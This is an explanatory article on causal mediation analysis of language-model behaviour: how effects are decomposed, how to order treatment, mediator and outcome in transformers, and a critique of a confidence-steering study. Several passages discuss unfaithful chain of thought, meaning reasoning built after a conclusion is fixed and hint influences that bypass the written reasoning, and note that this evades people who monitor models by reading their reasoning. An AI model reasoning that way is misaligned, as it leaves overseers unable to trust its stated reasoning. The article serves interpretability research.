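# Causal mediation analysis of language-model behaviour: ordering treatment, mediator and outcome, and testing for hidden confounding

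## Direct and indirect effects, and the parts of a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a family of methods for splitting the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Epidemiologists, psychologists and political scientists have long used it to study how a drug or a news story produces its effect. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in a text (the prompt) and produce a continuation. In this work, the first variable is usually a change to the prompt, the intermediate variable is something the model computes or writes on the way to its reply, and the last is some feature of the reply.

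The first variable is the *treatment* (A), a term from medical trials. A = 1 when the treatment is present and A = 0 when it is absent. The treatment changes the intermediate variable, the *mediator* (M), which then changes the *outcome* (Y).

Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C, first on its own and then with a hint saying that a professor favours B. The hint is the treatment, and the outcome is the probability that the model's final answer is B. Two obvious candidates for the mediator are the reasoning the model writes before it answers and an *activation*, a number or list of numbers that the model computes internally. If the hint raises the probability of B from 0.20 to 0.70, mediation analysis is used to estimate how much of that rise came through the reasoning (or the activation) and how much came by another route. This matters in practice because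 a person who checks the model by reading its reasoning is unlikely to catch an influence that bypasses it.

The definitions of direct and indirect effects come from statistics. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a 2001 conference paper whose online copy has the later date, defined the indirect effect for systems of any form. Earlier definitions had worked only for linear equations or had left the indirect effect vague. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) stated an assumption under which ordinary data are enough to estimate the indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for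 Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to language models by treating a model's internal parts as mediators between its input and its output.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a *position*, its place in the sequence. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. One calculation from input to probabilities is a *forward pass*.

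A language model computes its output through a stack of *layers*. At every position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own contribution to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head gives the current position and each earlier one a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds to the current position a mixture of information from all of them in those proportions. The rest of the layer works on each position separately, and its individual units are called *neurons*. GPT-2, the early OpenAI model on which Vig and colleagues did most of their work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each in its standard small version and 48 layers with 25 heads each in its largest. Any single head, neuron or stretch of residual stream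 can be the mediator.

A forward pass gives the probabilities for only one token. To write a whole reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. With *greedy decoding*, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same reply, apart from small numerical differences between machines. With *sampled decoding*, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give many replies.

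A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes in this way before its answer. Once written, the reasoning is part of the input to every later forward pass, and that is how it can affect the answer. But the hint is still in the input too, and attention heads can carry information from it straight to the position where the answer begins. So there are two routes:

hint → reasoning → answer

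hint → answer

### Four outcomes and the effects between them

A *potential outcome* is the value a variable would take under a stated condition, whether or not that condition ever held. M(0) is the reasoning the model would write without the hint, and M(1) is the reasoning it would write with the hint. Y(a, m) is the outcome when the treatment is a and the mediator is m. An ordinary run with the hint therefore gives Y(1, M(1)), and one without it gives Y(0, M(0)).

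The other two combinations never arise by themselves. Y(1, M(0)) is the probability of B when the hint stands in the prompt but the reasoning is what the model would have written had there been no hint. Y(0, M(1)) is the reverse: no hint in the prompt, and reasoning that a hint produced. With invented numbers for one question:

| | Reasoning as without the hint, M(0) | Reasoning as with the hint, M(1) |
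|---|---|---|
| No hint (A = 0) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hint (A = 1) | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The *total effect* is the difference between the two ordinary runs, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50.

The *pure direct effect* is the change in the outcome when we add the hint but keep the reasoning at its untreated value, which is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. The *pure indirect effect* is the change when we leave the hint out and change only the reasoning, to its treated value, which is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

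Together these make 0.35, which is 0.15 short of the total. The missing part is the *interaction*, which appears only when treatment and mediator change together:

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 0.70 − 0.35 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.15

An interaction of this sort would arise if reasoning that leans towards B shifted the answer further when the professor's opinion was also in the prompt. In some systems the interaction accounts for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act together against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

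The *total indirect effect* is the difference between the treated run and a run that keeps the hint in the prompt but returns the reasoning to its untreated value. It is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), or 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, and it equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* defines the matching total direct effect by holding the mediator at its treated value in both terms, which here gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The total effect of 0.50 is exactly the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect (0.15 + 0.35), or the pure indirect effect plus the total direct effect (0.20 + 0.30).

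An analyst could correctly report that either 40 or 70 per cent of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, depending on which indirect effect they use. The pure indirect effect (40 per cent) measures what the altered reasoning does on its own, and the total indirect effect (70 per cent) measures how much of the hint's influence would go away if someone restored the original reasoning. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) also gives a decomposition that averages the two versions, which would put the indirect effect at 0.275 and the direct effect at 0.225. A reader who sees only these averages cannot tell that there was an interaction.

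The term "natural indirect effect" is confusing because it covers both versions, and papers often use it without specifying which. Pearl keeps the treatment at its reference level and changes only the mediator, so his indirect effect is what others call the pure indirect effect. De Stavola, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding*, pair the pure direct effect with the total indirect effect because the two add up to the total effect. Pearl gets the same sum by taking the direct effect of adding the treatment and subtracting the indirect effect of *removing* it, which in the table is 0.15 − (0.35 − 0.70) = 0.50.

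Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. One of their prompts is "The nurse said that", and their outcome is the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which raises this ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1. The total effect, expressed as a proportional change, is about 92.6. To measure the pure indirect effect through a neuron, they keep "nurse" in the sentence but give the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". Over their data, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, which surprised them because the system is so nonlinear. This may not hold elsewhere, because they measured changes in a ratio, and an interaction that is absent on one scale can be present on another.

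The *controlled direct effect* is Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), where m is a value that the analyst chooses and imposes on every case in place of M(0) or M(1), such as one fixed paragraph of reasoning or none at all. It can differ sharply from the pure direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, the patient's untreated level, but it has one when aspirin is held at a positive dose. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin along with the drug needs the controlled direct effect. Suppose instead that a manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused the headaches that lead patients to take aspirin. The manufacturer needs the pure direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin in their own varying amounts.

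*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, which divides the pure direct effect into the controlled direct effect at m and a "reference interaction" that is zero when M(0) equals m. There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating an indirect effect requires shutting off the direct route, and as Pearl points out, there is no variable one could hold constant to do that.

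### Why a model can supply the outcome that a person cannot

We can't observe Y(1, M(0)) directly. For Pearl's patient, it is the state of health on the drug, with as much aspirin as the patient would have taken without the drug. Treating the patient shows us M(1), but we can observe M(0) only if the patient is not on the drug. This is one case of what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can see the same person both treated and untreated at the same time.

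Running more experiments on other people does not solve this problem. In what Chetty and Imai call a parallel design, researchers randomise only the treatment in one group, and both the treatment and the mediator in another. This identifies the controlled direct effect but not the natural effects, and without further assumptions the data are always consistent with an indirect effect of zero. Researchers still cannot tell whether the people whose mediator the treatment would change are also the people whose outcome depends on the mediator.

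A crossover design comes closer. Researchers observe a person's mediator and outcome under one condition, then switch that same person to the other condition while holding the mediator at the value it had before. This does reveal the crossed outcome, provided that nothing carries over from the first round to the second, which for people is often a bold assumption. (Holding the mediator is essential. Robins and Greenland had shown that a crossover trial of the treatment alone cannot separate the effects without special assumptions.)

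The crossover design is easy to run on a language model. The analyst first runs the model on the question without the hint and saves its reasoning. The analyst then runs it on the question with the hint, with the saved reasoning in place of the model's own, and records the probability of B. That probability is Y(1, M(0)). The first run has no carryover effect on the second, because running the model does not change its weights and the second run starts afresh. When the mediator is an activation, the same procedure is called patching. Vig and colleagues point out that an analyst can produce a model's output under any intervention on the same input, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

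With sampled decoding, M(0) is one draw from many possible texts, so the analyst has to repeat the procedure over many draws and average the results. The analyst must also be able to set the mediator, which for activations requires access to the model's internals. The notation Y(a, m) also relies on an assumption, spelled out by Imai and colleagues, that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how that value came about. If m is a complete text, this assumption is safe enough, because a forward pass over the same tokens gives the same result whoever wrote them. If m is a coarse label such as "the reasoning mentions the professor", many different texts fit it, so Y(1, m) has no single value.

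### Confounders and colliders

Analysts do not always set the mediator. Sometimes they only record it over many ordinary runs, and then they have to estimate the crossed outcomes from the way M and Y vary together. Two small causal graphs show how such an association can mislead. The first contains a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables:

reasoning ← difficulty of the question → answer

Hard questions might lead to both vaguer reasoning and more answers of B. Vague reasoning would then be correlated with B even if it had no influence on the answer. A variable that affects both M and Y in this way is called a *mediator-outcome confounder*. Comparing only questions of equal difficulty removes the false association, but this requires measuring difficulty.

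The second graph contains a *collider*, a common effect of two variables:

first coin → number of heads ← second coin

Unlike holding a confounder fixed, which removes a false association, holding a collider fixed creates one. *D-separation for applied researchers* (Hartwig, Feeney and Davies, 2025) gives the example of two fair coins thrown independently. Among throws with exactly one head, the coins are perfectly associated, because if one shows heads the other must show tails, even though neither coin influences the other. Selecting on a consequence of the collider can do the same thing. Sex and childhood nutrition both affect height, and height affects who plays basketball, so among basketball players sex and nutrition become associated even if they are independent in the population.

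A mediator can be a collider as well:

hint → reasoning ← difficulty → answer

Comparing runs with and without the hint that have the same sort of reasoning mixes the hint's direct effect with an effect of difficulty. Among runs with the same reasoning, the hint and the difficulty are no longer independent, even if the analyst assigned the hint at random. This is how the bias that Robins and Greenland warned of can arise.

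### Sequential ignorability and the product of slopes

*Sequential ignorability* is the assumption that rules such problems out. In the version of Imai and colleagues, with X for the covariates (background characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed) and ⊥ for "is independent of", it has two parts:

{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X

These conditions must hold for every m and for every combination of a and a′. The first means that, among cases with the same covariates, the treatment is as good as random. The second means that, among cases with the same treatment and covariates, the mediator is as good as random. Assigning the treatment by coin toss guarantees the first condition but not the second. Ohnishi and Li (2026) note in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* that the design of a study rarely supports the second condition, and according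 to Imai and colleagues, the assumption cannot be tested directly even in a randomised experiment.

Their paper uses the example of a study by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who showed 136 students one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. They then measured how much the students cared about public order (the mediator) and how far they would tolerate the Klan's speeches and rallies (the outcome). They could randomise the newscast but not the students' attitudes. A student's politics might well have shaped both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, in which case the second line does not hold.

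If both lines do hold, ordinary data yield the crossed outcome. Within each group of cases with the same covariates,

average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₘ E(Y | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

The formula takes the average outcome of the treated cases at each value of the mediator and weights it by how often that value occurs among the untreated. It also requires that every value of the mediator has some chance of occurring under both conditions. This requirement can easily fail in language models, because reasoning that cites the professor will hardly ever occur when the prompt mentions no professor.

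The older method, which psychologists know from a paper by Baron and Kenny of 1986, uses two linear regressions:

M = c₁ + bA + error

Y = c₂ + dA + gM + error

The slope b is the change in the mediator associated with the treatment, and g is the change in the outcome associated with a unit increase in the mediator at a fixed treatment. The indirect effect is their product, bg, and the direct effect is d. Imai and colleagues proved that this interpretation is correct if sequential ignorability holds and the equations have the right form. The second equation has no interaction between treatment and mediator, so it forces the pure and total indirect effects to be equal. Adding a term kAM lets them differ, with a pure indirect effect of bg and a total indirect effect of b(g + k).

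The four values in the table fit this scheme exactly if we code the two pieces of reasoning as M = 0 and M = 1. Then b = 1, d = 0.15, g = 0.20 and k = 0.15, which gives the same indirect effects as before, 0.20 and 0.35. If the analyst produces all four combinations equally often but fits the equation without the interaction term, the estimate of g is 0.275, halfway between the two indirect effects. The analyst could not fit the equation with ordinary runs alone, because the hint and the changed reasoning would always occur together. Regression needs runs with the same treatment but different mediator values, and whatever made those values differ may also have affected the answer.

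Baron and Kenny also required a total effect to establish mediation, but this is unnecessary because direct and indirect effects can cancel each other out. Chetty and Imai discuss a study of Taiwanese families in which the two effects may well have opposite signs. A younger brother takes resources away from an eldest daughter, but his birth also makes the parents more likely to stop having children, which leaves more for her.

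The regression method can also go wrong when slopes differ from case to case, because it multiplies the average slopes instead of averaging the products. Suppose that on half the questions the hint moves the mediator by 3 units and each unit moves the outcome by −1, while on the other half the figures are −1 and 3. Both average slopes are 1, so the method gives an indirect effect of 1, but the true indirect effect is −3 on every question. An analyst who can set the mediator avoids this error by computing the effect for each question and then averaging.

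## Choosing the treatment, the mediator and the outcome in the right order

Direct and indirect effects are only meaningful if the treatment comes before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) writes this order as A → X → Y, where X is one or more mediators. In a study of people, the order is usually clear from when things happened, as when students watch a newscast and then fill in a questionnaire. In a language model, the order depends on how the network's components are connected, and an analyst can work it out before running anything. This check is useful because an experiment with the variables in the wrong order still returns an estimate, which can look reasonable.

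### What can affect what

Each layer of a transformer takes as input the residual stream produced by the layer below. A causal attention mask prevents its attention heads from using later positions (*DropKV*, 2026). *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) points out that heads also cannot use higher-layer representations of earlier positions. When a head in layer 13 attends to an earlier word, it uses layer 12's representation of that word, even if the model has already computed layer 40's.

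Within one forward pass, the residual stream leaving layer 12 at position 30 can influence layers 13 and above at position 30 and later. It cannot influence anything in layer 12 or below, or anything at an earlier position. Within each layer of GPT-2, the attention heads run in parallel and the neurons then process the result, so a head can affect the neurons but not the other heads in that layer.

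Fan and colleagues thought this arrangement wasteful and built the Feedback Transformer, in which every layer can read a blend of all the layers' outputs at earlier positions. The rule about layers does not hold for that design, so an analyst should first confirm that the model is an ordinary transformer.

Generation adds another route, because each token the software picks enters the network at the first layer, at the next position. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes this as a loop. At each step, the model takes in the new token and the *key-value cache*, and returns an updated cache and the probabilities for the next token. The cache stores the numbers that attention heads read from earlier positions, so the model doesn't have to compute them again.

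Suppose an analyst adds a vector at layer 40 while the model is generating its first word. The effect can reach later positions through the cache, but only in layers above 40. The vector can also change which word is generated, and the new word then affects every layer at later positions. A treatment near the top of the network can therefore change a mediator near the bottom, if the mediator is at a later position.

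A layer-10 activation at a later position can therefore differ between the steered and unsteered runs only if their tokens differ somewhere up to that position, however strong the steering. Under greedy decoding, the analyst can check for such a difference by comparing the two texts. Under sampled decoding, the analyst must either use the same random draws in both runs or average over many draws.

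The cache itself does not change an unaltered model's behaviour. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports that six models each generated 30 tokens with the cache, and generated the same tokens when the whole sequence was recomputed at every step.

But a treatment can also act on the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that alters the prompt's stored entries once, after the model has processed the prompt. An edit at layer 5 of the eighth token then can't affect layer 6 of that token, even though the order of layers and positions would allow it, because the model has already computed that layer and, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains, does not recompute it. The edit affects only tokens that the model processes afterwards.

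An analyst therefore needs three coordinates for each variable: the generation step at which the model computes it (or the analyst changes it), its position and its layer. In the same step, an influence needs a higher layer and the same or a later position. In a later step, it needs either a higher layer, which it can reach through the cache, or a changed token in between. Some examples:

| Treatment | Mediator | Can the treatment reach the mediator? |
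|---|---|---|
| Hint before the question | Layer 10, last token of the question | Yes |
| Hint after the question | Layer 10, last token of the question | No |
| Vector added at layer 20, last token of the prompt | Layer 10, same token | No |
| Vector added at layer 20, last token of the prompt | Layer 25, same token | Yes |
| Vector added at layer 20, last token of the prompt | Layer 10, third generated token | Only if it changes one of the first three generated tokens |
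| Edit to the cache after the model has processed the prompt | Any layer, any token of the prompt | No |

The analyst then repeats the check for the step from mediator to outcome.

Passing the check shows that an influence is possible, but an experiment is needed to show that it exists. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies a model that answers a question and then reports how confident it is. Blocking all later positions from attending to the last token of the answer changed the report in 50 per cent of cases. Leaving open a single link, from a position just after the answer back to that token, reduced the figure to 20 per cent. Blocking the position that produces the report from attending directly to the answer had little effect, about 10 per cent, the same as a control. The information seems to go from the answer to the position after it, and from there to the report. A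 mediator at that middle position would be in the right place and have experimental evidence to support it.

### When the treatment enters after the mediator

The experiments in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) place the hint, a sentence of the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", before the question. The activations at every question token can therefore carry information about the hint.

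Suppose an analyst puts the same sentence after the question instead, and chooses as the mediator the residual stream at the question's last token. The mask prevents that token from reading the hint. So M(1) = M(0), and the total indirect effect is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 0

The pure indirect effect is zero for the same reason. The analyst would get this result with any hint, in any layer of any ordinary transformer, so it is not evidence against mediation. Replacing the chosen token's activation with one from a different question might still change the answer completely, and the token might well mediate the hint's effect if the hint came first.

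This mistake is easy to detect by comparing the mediator's values in two ordinary runs, one with the hint and one without. If the values agree to within rounding error, the indirect effect is zero and patching is unnecessary. If they differ and patching still has no effect, the zero indirect effect is a finding about the model.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports informative near-zero results of this kind. The treatment was a learned prefix, a string of input vectors trained to sway a model's judgement of syllogisms. The researchers placed it before the prompt and then, at one layer, copied in activations from a run without it. For 24 cases in which a Gemma model judged validity, copying the activations at all the prompt tokens gave a restoration score of 0.786. Copying them only at the token just before the answer gave 0.012, and copying them only at the syllogism gave about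 zero. The prefix comes before all of these tokens and could have affected any of them, so the low scores are evidence about how this model carries the prefix's influence at that layer.

Adding a prefix of m tokens also shifts the rest of the prompt, so token i of the original becomes token i + m. The paper therefore matches tokens by content. An analyst who added a nine-token hint and matched tokens by number would overwrite the activation at token 30, originally token 21, with that of a different word. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the untreated prompt keeps the positions aligned, but it changes the comparison from "hint against nothing" to "hint against filler".

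### Steer first, overwrite last

When the treatment is an added vector, the analyst may want to add it at the same layer and position as the mediator. Two operations then occur at one site, and the result depends on which comes first.

Suppose the mediator is a single number, with M(0) = 1. Steering adds 2 to it, so M(1) = 3. The outcome is Y = 3M + A, where A is any effect steering has by other routes, such as acting at other positions. To find the total indirect effect, the analyst keeps the steering on and resets the mediator to 1.

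| Run | Value of M that later layers read | Y |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 3 |
| Steering | 3 | 10 |
| Steering, then reset M to 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reset M to 1, then steering | 3 | 10 |

The total effect is 10 − 3 = 7. The correct order is to apply the steering and then reset the mediator, which gives a total indirect effect of 10 − 4 = 6 and a direct effect of 1. If the analyst resets the mediator first, the steering then adds 2 to it and the outcome is 10 again. The analyst then reports an indirect effect of zero, although the mediator accounts for six sevenths of the total effect.

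The same thing happens with the operations that researchers use in practice. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), on how models settle on a language to write in, gives a formula for each. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation h, and ablation removes whatever part of h lies along d, measured from an average μ:

steering: h′ = h + αΔd

ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

Here α is the strength, Δ is the typical distance between two languages along d, and d has length one. Let c be the part of h − μ that lies along d. Steering followed by ablation takes c to c + αΔ and then to 0, so the steering along d is gone. Ablation followed by steering takes c to 0 and then to αΔ, so nearly everything depends on the steering. (Ablation gives every case the same fixed value instead of its own M(0), so the effect that remains is a controlled direct effect.)

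This error is easy to miss. In PyTorch, the library most researchers use for this work, functions attached to the same site run in the order the analyst attached them, unless the analyst specifies otherwise. If the steering acts in an earlier layer than the mediator, the operations already run in the right order. If the steering acts on every generated token, the reset has to as well.

The analyst can catch the error by recording the value that the next layer received and comparing it with the intended one after the run. In the toy case, the recorded value is 1 in the correct run and 3 in the faulty run. The recording has to come after both operations, because a reading taken between the reset and the steering would be 1 even in the faulty run.

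Another check is to keep the steering on and set the mediator to the value it already has under steering, which should leave Y unchanged at 10. In the faulty order, the mediator goes to 3 and then to 5, and Y comes out as 16.

This mistake does not affect the pure indirect effect, because the steering is off when the analyst sets the mediator to 3. The effect is correctly computed as 9 − 3 = 6. An analyst who computes both indirect effects but gets the order wrong in the total one will find a pure indirect effect of 6, a total indirect effect of 0 and an apparent interaction of −6, in a system that has no interaction. A large negative interaction at a site that receives both operations is a good reason to read the mediator back.

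### Keeping the mediator distinct from the outcome

A mediator can be in the right place and still be a poor choice because it is too close to the outcome. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* reports a test that replaced one run's residual stream with another's at a single layer and let the model continue. The output exactly matched that of the run that supplied the replacement, at all 30 layers of one small model and all 24 of another. So if the treatment is an edit to the prompt and the mediator is the entire residual stream at some layer, the indirect effect will always be 100 per cent of the total, because everything the model does with the prompt has to pass through that stream.

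Smaller mediators have a milder form of the problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation copied from one run into another already depends on all the earlier layers of the run it came from. A large indirect effect through a late activation may therefore reflect computation in much earlier layers.

In the worst case, the mediator is part of the outcome. *Part 4* of an online tutorial on consumer experiments gives examples where the treatment is an eco-label and the mediator is how sustainable people think the product is. Mediation makes sense if the outcome is how much of their own money people spend, which is clearly different from the mediator. If the outcome is an overall rating of the product, with items such as "responsible" and "eco-friendly", the two measures may record the same favourable reaction. If it is a sustainability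 index that includes the mediator as an item, the mediator will predict the outcome whether or not it causes anything. The tutorial accepts some overlap. For example, believing that a product does less environmental harm might make people expect it to last longer, but a researcher has to argue for that and measure the two separately.

For a language model, the equivalent of the sustainability index is a mediator computed from the same output probabilities that determine the answer. The analyst can check whether the mediator could change without changing the outcome, for a reason other than the change being too small to matter. This cannot happen if the outcome is just a rule applied to the mediator.

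An explanation that the model writes after its answer cannot mediate that answer, because the answer was already complete. Rewriting the explanation will therefore always give an indirect effect of zero. The answer can influence the explanation, since it is in the model's context when the model writes the explanation. The explanation can mediate a later outcome, such as a revised answer or the answer to a follow-up question, so an analyst should say which answer is the outcome.

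Reasoning that comes before the answer can mediate the treatment's effect on that answer, but this is not guaranteed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes that a model may in effect fix its conclusion early and then build a justification for it, even though it produces one token at a time. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a conclusion a "pre-committed answer".

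### A worked case: confidence and abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models decline to answer questions because their confidence is low. Their formal mediation analysis of steering shows how much the result depends on the choice of mediator.

They took 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In Phase 1 the model had to choose one of the four. In Phase 2 it could also reply "5" to abstain, and the prompt encouraged caution by saying, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. In Phase 3 they steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 500 of the questions with the Phase 2 prompt. In Phase 4 they told the models how confident to be before answering.

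Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to an option's number as its next token. Kumaran and colleagues adjusted these probabilities by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant so that the probabilities better match how often the model is right. Writing C₁ to C₄ for the confidence in the real options and C₅ for the confidence in abstaining, they defined a margin:

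m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

The steering vector comes from 50 Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low one. It is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 for the answer and 0.12 for abstaining. In the low-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27, so the model was close to abstaining on those questions. The vector may therefore encode a tendency to output "5", the abstain option, as well as uncertainty.

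As expected, adding the vector made Gemma answer more often, and subtracting it made Gemma abstain more often. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5 per cent under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0 per cent under the strongest high-confidence steering, compared with about 28 per cent without steering. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. Because the researchers set the steering themselves, these results are good evidence that the vector affects abstention.

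The mediation analysis was meant to explain how. Kumaran and colleagues compared two routes. The *confidence shift* is the rise in the best real option's confidence minus the rise in the confidence in abstaining, compared with the unsteered run on the same question. The *policy shift* is a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. They estimated both routes by regression, using a logistic equation for abstention, so the coefficients are in log-odds:

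| Route | Steering to mediator | Mediator to abstention | Product | Reported share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |

The total coefficient was −0.82, and the direct coefficient was −0.32 with both mediators in the equation. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence, and add the two shares to get 93.3 per cent.

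The direct coefficient is 39 per cent of the total, not the remaining 6.7 per cent, and the three parts add up to −1.09, about a third more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, attribute it to the logistic equation and regard the relative sizes as still interpretable. In logistic regression, adding a strong predictor tends to enlarge the other coefficients, so the total (from an equation without the mediators) is not on the same scale as the parts (from one with them).

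There is a more basic problem with the confidence shift. The paper's formula, with "base" for the unsteered run, is

[max(C₁…C₄) − max(C₁…C₄)base] − [C₅ − C₅base]

Putting the steered terms together and the unsteered terms together gives

[max(C₁…C₄) − C₅] − [max(C₁…C₄)base − C₅base] = m − m(base)

So the confidence shift is the change in the margin m, the same margin that Kumaran and colleagues used to build the steering vector. Gemma's replies came from greedy decoding, so the model abstains when C₅ is larger than each of the other four, which is to say when m is below zero. Temperature scaling makes no difference to this, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Apart from ties, and any reply whose most probable token is not one of the five numbers, the outcome is therefore fixed by arithmetic:

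the model abstains if m(base) + confidence shift < 0

The published averages fit this. Without steering, average confidence was 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for abstaining, a margin of 0.12. Each unit of steering changes the margin by 0.11, so the strongest low-confidence setting (−2) lowers it by 0.22, to about −0.10. At that setting, the model abstained in most of its replies.

Once we account for a question's baseline margin and its confidence shift, steering has no remaining effect on abstention. The indirect effect through the margin must therefore be 100 per cent, whatever the vector does inside the network. A vector that only made the token "5" less likely, without affecting confidence, would reduce abstention through the same margin, so we cannot use this analysis to distinguish a change in confidence from any other change that makes the model answer more often.

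The regression probably gave 67.1 per cent because it included the confidence shift but not the baseline margin. Suppose two questions have baseline margins of 0.10 and 0.30, and the same steering lowers both by 0.20. The first ends at −0.10 and the model abstains, while the second ends at 0.10 and the model answers. The steering and the mediator are the same in both cases but the outcomes differ, and the regression treats the difference as noise. Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the baseline from the mediator to remove differences between questions, but the outcome still depended on it. If they had included the baseline as a separate predictor, the equation could have predicted every abstention, and its coefficients would have grown without limit.

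The policy shift has problems too. The researchers fitted one curve to the steered runs and another to the unsteered runs, each relating abstention to the best real option's confidence, and measured the gap between them. The steered curve is therefore fitted to the same abstentions that the mediator is supposed to explain. The rule that turns probabilities into a reply also never changes, since greedy decoding picks the most probable option in every run. If the best real option has a confidence of 0.30 in both runs, but steering lowers the confidence in abstaining from 0.35 to 0.25, the model switches from abstaining to answering. A curve based only on the best real option's confidence would register this as a change of policy.

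Kumaran and colleagues state two assumptions behind their causal reading: that there is "no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention", and that steering precedes the confidence shift, which precedes abstention. The first holds by design. The second is true only in the sense that the software must compute the probabilities before it can pick the largest. They do not list the other half of sequential ignorability, which is that no hidden common cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. They did worry that easy questions might both respond more to steering and lead to fewer abstentions, so they repeated the analysis of the confidence shift with a measure of difficulty included. The mediated share was 71.0 per cent, or 70.5 per cent with difficulty measured on Gemma itself. They also say that the within-question comparison controls for stable differences between questions,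 and they cite the weak correlation between the mediators (−0.24) to support treating them as parallel routes. None of this solves the problem of a mediator that determines the outcome by arithmetic, because the arithmetic is the same for easy and hard questions.

The other phases give better evidence that confidence matters, because the researchers measured confidence in Phase 1, under a prompt with no option to abstain, and so separately from the Phase 2 decision. Gemma abstained on 27.2 per cent of questions in Phase 2, and an increase of 0.1 in its Phase 1 confidence was associated with about 43 per cent lower odds of abstaining, after adjustment for difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent, and the same increase was associated with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty,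 question wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. The fit was modest, however. Pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing the average rate, was 0.106 for GPT-4o with confidence alone and 0.084 for Gemma with confidence and difficulty.

In Phase 4 the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. Higher thresholds produced more abstention. Adding Phase 1 confidence improved the prediction of abstention, raising pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o but only from 0.342 to 0.368 for Gemma. Gemma had largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Varying the threshold is an intervention on the instructions, but the researchers only measured Phase 1 confidence,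 so its link with abstention could still have a common cause.

A Phase 4 result also counts against the mediator in Phase 3. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues compared Phase 1 confidence with confidence measured during Phase 4. The Phase 4 measure predicted abstention very closely (a correlation of −0.91), and the threshold added little to the prediction. They concluded that this measure was "post-decisional" and could not stand for the belief behind the choice, because it already reflected the instruction and the choice. The Phase 3 confidence shift is open to the same objection, because it also comes from the run in which the model decides whether to abstain, and from the same probabilities.

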